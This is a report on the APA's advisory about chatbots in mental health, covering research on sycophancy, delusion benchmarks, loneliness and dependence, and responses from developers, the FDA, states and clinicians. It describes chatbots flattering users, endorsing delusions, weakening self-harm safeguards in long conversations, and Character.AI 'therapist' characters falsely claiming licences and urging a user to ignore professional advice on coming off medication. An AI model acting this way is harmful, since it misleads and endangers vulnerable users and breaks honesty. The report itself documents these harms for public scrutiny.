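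The other paper supports the statement directly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics, including gun rights and abortion (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, inflated their view of themselves. The researchers wrote of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI". However, political arguments differ from conversations about mental health, and the advisory does not mention that the experiments were about politics.

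Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied problems closer to those people bring to a therapist. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants either read about a conflict or discussed one of their own with a model. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made them less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. An earlier version (2025) reports that the sycophantic model in the live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment did not exaggerate their flattery.

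*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which lasted three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. At the end, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with others, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

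That difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Sycophancy had no significant effect on people's mood, their intellectual humility or how well they felt understood by other humans. The researchers had chosen topics where agreement was likely to be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Their main reasons were that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Companies have a commercial reason to supply the sycophantic style if users prefer it.

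### Architecture, training or product design

APA attributes part of the risk to the "core architecture of many LLMs, which are often engineered for maximum engagement". It gives no source for this, and "architecture" is the wrong word. In machine learning, the architecture is the structure of the network, which does not determine whether a model flatters people. Ibrahim and colleagues made all three of their chatbots from the same GPT-4o model by changing its instructions and editing its output. Training still had an effect, since they needed a second pass to remove leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

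Product design can increase use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text.

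But people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used text, after adjusting for time spent. People assigned personal topics were also less dependent than those who chose freely, though slightly lonelier. A more human-like product therefore held people's attention longer without making them more dependent at a given level of use. APA treats human-like features as a cause of dependence, but this trial does not support such a simple link.

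Because the problem lies in training and product design rather than in the architecture, developers can reduce it in their existing models without building a new kind of model.

### Whether newer models behave better

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. Each model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and another model judged its reply for 16 behaviours. The table shows how often three groups of these behaviours appeared.

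| Source of replies | Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | Relational, such as expressing romantic affection | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

The rates don't represent ordinary use, as they are high partly because the researchers selected harmful conversations. Comparing the models is more informative. OpenAI's models improved greatly, but newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

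Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test with only short exchanges could miss this effect.

The judging model matched human labels about 78% of the time, and 18 people can't represent all users. Moore and colleagues published in August 2026, so their results don't cover models released since then. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a similar improvement between two older products, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as GPT-4o and escalated them about a sixth as strongly, but it was still about half as sycophantic. Developers seem to have made more progress on the most alarming behaviour than on the everyday agreement behind it.

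### Loneliness and dependence

APA's evidence on dependence is weaker than its evidence on sycophancy. It cites two studies for the claim that chatbots can foster unhealthy dependence. Laestadius and colleagues (2022) examined mental health harms from emotional dependence on the companion chatbot Replika, which fits the claim well. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024) has a title that suggests a benefit, and Dohnány and colleagues cite it among studies in which users described benefits, including reduced suicidal thinking. A chatbot might help some users and make others dependent, but APA does not mention the reported reduction in suicidal thinking.

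APA also writes that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person, citing Common Sense Media's 2025 report *Talk, trust, and trade-offs*. The figure's meaning depends on who answered and what they were asked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) put the use of AI companions among US teenagers at up to 70%. If the 33% refers only to those users, it amounts to about 23% of all teenagers. "Would rather" also implies a preference, but a teenager may have discussed a serious matter with a chatbot without preferring to. On either reading, the figure measures confiding in a chatbot, which is not the same as depending on it.

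It is also hard to tell whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the required minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

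Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year, which let them see which change came first. Greater use of chatbots for companionship predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later. Following people over time still can't rule out a third cause, such as a bereavement that changes a person's habits first and their mood later.

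Experiments on companion chatbots have found little sign of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companions relieved loneliness. However, these average results may not apply to a vulnerable minority. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions.

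In the most direct test so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

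Productivity, rather than company, was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of these participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected. Some reported that, without AI, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Chatbots may therefore reduce human contact even without emotional dependence, by answering questions that people used to ask each other. APA's warning signs, such as hiding one's use or preferring the chatbot to people, would not reveal this loss of contact.

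The study also has limits. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Together, the studies suggest that loneliness can draw people to chatbots and that heavy use may add a little to it, but they don't show that chatbots make most users lonely.

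### What psychologists report

In April 2026, APA asked psychologists what they were seeing in their patients. APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* gives the results from 1,242 licensed psychologists in the United States. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots:

- 68% had discussed or noticed patients feeling supported or validated by a chatbot;
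- 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills;
- 36% said patients were developing a level of dependency;
- 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions.

These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients. If 100 psychologists each had 40 patients who used chatbots, and 15 of the psychologists had each seen one patient develop delusions, the survey figure would be 15%, but only 15 of the 4,000 patients (about 0.4%) would have been affected.

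Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with worrying cases may have been more likely to respond. The answers are clinicians' impressions, and a psychologist can't easily tell whether a chatbot caused a patient's delusion or the patient was already becoming ill and talked to the chatbot about it. The survey doesn't cover people without a therapist. It does show that many psychologists see benefits as well as harms, since 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so.

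## What APA asked of developers, regulators and clinicians, and what they have done

The American Psychological Association (APA) made its most demanding requests of the companies that build chatbots and the officials who regulate them, because a psychologist can help a patient use a chatbot more safely but can't change how it behaves. Some of these companies and officials have since taken steps toward what APA wanted, but they were already under pressure to do so from lawsuits and older state laws.

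### Developers

APA asked developers to:

- disclose "clearly and persistently" that the user is talking to an AI, and state prominently that the tool can't replace care from a qualified professional;
- add "nudges" to take breaks, limit the chatbot's memory, and reduce the features that make it seem human;
- detect and interrupt harmful conversations, and rigorously test how the product connects a user in crisis to human help, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline;
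- submit every model intended for wellness or mental health support to an independent audit of safety, efficacy, bias and data security before release;
- keep having people review a representative sample of conversations after release.

Taken literally, the audit request would exempt ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not build it for wellness or mental health support. APA is relying on a product's stated purpose, as it criticises regulators for doing. APA separately asks for independent testing of any system that minors can use, which would cover ChatGPT.

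Character.AI already came close to meeting the APA's request for persistent disclosure. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report by two US consumer groups, describes two notices on the platform. One appears when a user opens a chat with a therapist character and says that this is not a real person or licensed professional, but it disappears once the user sends a message. The other stays below the text box and tells users to treat everything the AI says as fiction. The Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity, goes further and asks that chatbots repeat the reminder during the conversation, "not just on the page beside or below it".

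Character.AI did the opposite of what APA wanted on breaks. After their test chats, Hengesbach and Winters received regular emails that seemed to come from the therapist character and invited them to read a new message. The company did bar under-18s from open-ended chats starting on 25 November 2025, twelve days after APA published the advisory. By then it already faced several lawsuits from the families of teenage users, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle five.

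OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and said it was working to strengthen them. An Anthropic researcher gave TechCrunch a likely reason, which Hengesbach and Winters quote: as a conversation grows, its earlier messages influence the next reply more than the model's training does. Sentio, an institute that trains therapists, reports that none of the six popular chatbots it tested on simulated mental health crises met clinical standards. They did reasonably well when a user stated the crisis outright, but less well when the chatbots had to infer it.

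APA calls human review of sampled conversations "the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks". Sampling works well for common problems such as flattery, but badly for rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read about 30,000. Companies would also need software that flags risky conversations for people to check. Either way, strangers would read some of the most private things users write, and APA does not explain how to reconcile this with its requests on privacy.

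### Whether a chatbot should remember

APA wants developers to limit memory "to prevent the illusion of a continuous relationship". A chatbot that asks how a user's mother is recovering can feel more like a friend than one that starts fresh each day. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 87 chatbots for *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* and found that some already let users switch off memory between sessions, but APA asks developers to build in the limit themselves.

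But a chatbot that forgets earlier conversations can miss a danger that builds up over several of them. Suppose a man mentions on Monday that he has stopped sleeping, on Wednesday that he has given away his guitar, and on Friday that his family would manage fine without him. Each remark might seem like the result of a bad day, but a therapist who had heard all three would ask him about suicide. A chatbot without memory would have only the last remark. It also couldn't recognise that a woman with OCD was asking for the same reassurance as the day before.

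A model with memory may still fail to detect the pattern. In the *DelusionEval* tests, models more often failed to discourage self-harm when they had 350 earlier messages. Limiting memory between sessions also doesn't affect a single very long conversation.

One compromise would be a chatbot that forgets personal details while a separate safety system records warning signs. The company would then hold a file on the user's state of mind. That conflicts with another of APA's requests, a legal right to "mental privacy", which would protect data that AI can use to infer people's mental or emotional state without their consciously disclosing it. APA does not discuss this conflict. A reasonable starting point would be to keep only signs of serious danger, delete them after a short time, and ban any other use.

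### How a product's claims decide its regulation

The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by the purpose its maker claims for it. Its guidance *General Wellness*, issued on 6 January 2026, replaced a 2019 version but kept the policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The table shows how the policy might treat one chatbot, with the same model and replies, under four different descriptions.

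| What the maker claims | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Nothing about health | Not a medical device |
| "Helps you manage stress" | Wellness product, with no FDA review if low-risk |
| "Helps you live well with anxiety" | Possibly still a wellness product, if the maker promises no measurable clinical result |
| "Treats anxiety disorder" | Medical device, which normally needs FDA authorisation |

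The stress example comes from Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026), and the "live well" example from the law firm Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*. The intended-use gap is that a user with an anxiety disorder would face the same risks in all four cases, but the FDA would normally review only the last product.

Honigman adds that a low-risk product must not be an implant, penetrate the skin, or involve a technology that may pose a risk without regulatory controls. The FDA could perhaps apply the last condition to chatbots that mishandle crises. But the guidance never mentions AI, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by the maker of a wellness app.

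Regulating chatbots by use is hard because people use ChatGPT for recipes and computer code as well as for grief, and few would want the FDA to review all of it. APA asks for separate evidence-based standards for each category of product "regardless of intent". The Jed Foundation would apply strong standards whenever a tool gives mental health advice, however it is marketed. This rule is clearer because it regulates a function instead of a whole product, but someone would still have to decide when a chat about a bad week becomes mental health advice.

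### What APA asked of the FDA, and what the FDA did

On 6 November 2025, Wright presented six requests to the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on APA's behalf:

1. Make the FDA's existing transparency guidelines a baseline requirement.
2. Update regulations to deal with the difference between a product's stated purpose and its actual use.
3. Require stronger evidence before release, and stronger monitoring afterwards, for all digital mental health tools.
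4. Set clear, enforceable standards for all such tools.
5. Create a new or inter-agency way to assess whether generative AI works as therapy.
6. Publish a list of the products the FDA has cleared and of those under "enforcement discretion", meaning that the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements against them.

A week later, APA repeated the second, fourth and fifth of these in the advisory. It left out the public list, which was one of the most practical ideas because consumers can't easily tell whether the FDA has reviewed an app, decided not to, or never looked at it. Wright also asked for clarity about whether the FDA or the company decides that a product falls under enforcement discretion.

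Wright told the committee that she knew of no AI chatbot with FDA clearance for mental health but expected some soon. A year later there were still none, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published on 20 November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review, but GAO says this does not guarantee authorisation. Moen counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. In July the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, as an "adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care". Motivista is not a chatbot, but APA wants chatbots to have the same role.

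The FDA has also begun to let some companies reach patients without prior authorisation. In its TEMPO pilot, makers of digital health devices can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect data on how their devices perform. The FDA plans to admit up to 40 participants, and MedTech Dive reports that the pilot has four so far. One of the four is Limbic, whose AI service Unpacked provides CBT. Limbic's technology uses generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

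The pilot partly reverses the order APA asked for, since patients use the product while the company is still gathering evidence. But Moen notes that participating devices must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, so patients in the pilot will have more protection than most people who talk to ChatGPT about their depression. The pilot could also produce the evidence researchers still lack on chatbots as adjuncts to treatment. That evidence will be more useful if the companies compare their patients with similar people who did not use the product.

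On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments on how to assess risk, evaluate products before release and monitor them afterwards. Wright raised similar subjects. The paper does not cover products whose makers claim no medical purpose. Moen adds that guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments is on the FDA's list of planned documents, with no publication date.

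### Chatbots that claim to be clinicians

APA asked developers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and asked lawmakers to make this illegal. Hengesbach and Winters showed why in their test of five of Character.AI's most popular generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. One researcher exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character, playing an adult with anxiety and depression who took antidepressants and was unhappy with them and with the psychiatrist who prescribed them.

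One character falsely claimed to be licensed. Two at first urged the user to consult a doctor but then gave the user a plan for coming off the medication. One of them, after recommending tapering only under a doctor's guidance, told the user to "forget the professional advice for a moment". Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice.

One researcher's five conversations can't show how often this happens, and the researcher kept bringing up stopping the medication, though a distressed patient might do the same. The test also shows the limits of disclosure, since the notice below the text box was on screen while the characters gave this advice.

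APA's proposed ban on false licences would not solve the whole problem either. APA notes that "therapist" is an unregulated term in most states, so a company could obey the ban and still offer a "therapist" character that gives the same advice about medication.

### Privacy

All five characters also promised confidentiality, which a human therapist would have legal and professional duties to maintain after making such a promise. Character.AI's terms allow it to distribute and commercialise what users write, and Hengesbach and Winters found no way for users to prevent their conversations from being used to train its models.

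APA wants a law that makes the most protective settings the default and bans companies from selling health or personal data from AI conversations or using it commercially without approval. By contrast, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbots to target advertising since 16 December 2025, a month after the advisory, according to Hengesbach and Winters.

Protective defaults matter because users struggle to judge privacy settings for themselves, and some never open the settings menu. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support how various settings would affect them. The option to delete conversations increased their willingness to confide in a chatbot the most, though participants doubted that deletion would remove everything. An option to keep conversations out of training had less effect, and many found it hard to understand. The study measured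 reactions to imagined products, so actual behaviour may differ. Kwesi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which giving people more control over their data led them to disclose more, which could leave them more exposed.

### State laws and Congress

Several states acted before APA published the advisory. Kwesi and colleagues summarise the main laws:

- Illinois and Nevada ban AI from providing mental health treatment.
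- California requires chatbots to have suicide prevention protocols and to disclose that they are AI.
- New York requires companion chatbots that respond to emotions to notify users.

California and New York require some of what APA asks of developers. Illinois and Nevada go further than APA, which advises people not to rely on chatbots for treatment but does not ask for a ban on AI treatment. Kwesi and colleagues point out that the state laws mainly apply to companies that claim to provide mental health services and to licensed professionals who use AI. The laws largely don't address the use of general-purpose chatbots for support, so the intended-use gap exists in state law too.

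APA wants action "particularly at the federal level". The Jed Foundation supports federal rules but wants them to set a minimum that states can exceed. In its response to the advisory, it warned that some new proposals could prevent states from adopting stronger protections. Hengesbach and Winters also want new laws, including mandatory safety testing, but argue that regulators can already use laws against unfair and deceptive practices. APA had tried that approach in its 2024 letter to the FTC. Using those laws may be the quickest way to deal with false licences and false promises of confidentiality, because both are deceptive whatever the product's official purpose.

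### Clinicians

APA asks clinicians to start conversations with patients about chatbots, agree with them on how and when to use them, and regularly review any advice the chatbots have given. It also asks clinicians to explain which information is unsafe to share. For patients with anxiety or OCD, APA wants clinicians to watch for reassurance-seeking. It asks them to screen for risky patterns in patients with autism, psychosis, substance misuse or a history of self-harm, and to check whether isolated patients are using a chatbot in place of people. APA admits that many clinicians are "currently ill-equipped" to give this advice, and asks graduate programmes and professional organisations to train them.

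In 2026 APA supplied some of the missing detail in an article for clinicians, *Discussing AI use in therapy*. According to Sentio, whose research the article cites, it recommends four steps:

1. Ask every new patient about AI use, and make clear that it is common.
2. Find out what the patient uses the chatbot for, since this may reveal what is missing from treatment or from the patient's life.
3. Ask permission to discuss concerns, for example with the question "Have any responses been less helpful or made you feel worse?"
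4. Invite the patient to bring chatbot replies to later sessions.

Sentio's own research found that most patients do not volunteer that they use AI, often because they don't realise it is relevant, so the first step is probably the most useful. It takes less than a minute.

APA also published a guide for the public in June 2026. According to APA's press release, it advises users to check AI-generated health information with a practitioner, ask for strategies based on research, prompt the chatbot to challenge their thinking, and keep it from replacing sleep, work or time with other people. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* lists suitable uses, such as organising one's thoughts, exploring coping strategies and preparing for an appointment. The guide advises against using AI for diagnosis, major life decisions or support in a crisis.

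The guide keeps APA's position that AI can't replace a clinician but makes it easier to follow. It is also slightly more permissive than the advisory, which accepts chatbots only alongside therapy that is already under way. A person without a therapist could use AI to organise their thoughts or look up coping strategies, as the guide suggests, but would find it harder to check the results with a practitioner.

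A clinician quoted in UNC Health's *Should You Use an AI Chatbot for Therapy?* warns that when users ask a chatbot to challenge them, it does not always work. The advice to do so also depends on users suspecting that they might be wrong, which someone with a delusion usually does not, so it is far more useful for everyday grievances, such as annoyance with a colleague, than for delusions.

APA has also started rating the scientific backing and privacy protections of mental health tools, including AI products, through a new "digital badge" programme, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. For products that take part, the badges could give consumers some of the information Wright wanted the FDA to publish.

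### Reactions and the question of self-interest

Other organisations have mostly supported APA. The Jed Foundation called the advisory one of the clearest statements yet on the subject, but is stricter about companion chatbots, which it considers too risky for minors. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports similar concerns in a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support, and 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight.

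These practitioners, like APA's members, earn their living from work that chatbots might replace. APA's call for more investment in clinicians and broader insurance coverage would directly benefit its members. A sceptic could reasonably read the advisory as a profession protecting its own interests. S. Gabe Hatch, who warned in 2025 against letting regulation hold back innovation, had an opposing interest as an AI entrepreneur.

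Evans, APA's chief executive, told Scientific American that psychologists would be willing to build on the technology, but that nothing on the market was good enough yet. In APA's 2026 survey, 40% of psychologists were optimistic that chatbots could help patients when no professional is available. This is some evidence that psychologists are not uniformly hostile to the technology, though even those who welcome it could overestimate how much their involvement is needed.

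Agreement from sources without a professional stake is more persuasive. GAO, which has no stake in clinicians' incomes, also concluded that purpose-built chatbots are not a replacement for qualified providers. Hengesbach and Winters, who write for consumer groups, share APA's concerns about general-purpose chatbots. However, neither source is a fully independent check, because GAO relies partly on the views of unnamed experts, and Hengesbach and Winters cite APA's advisory.
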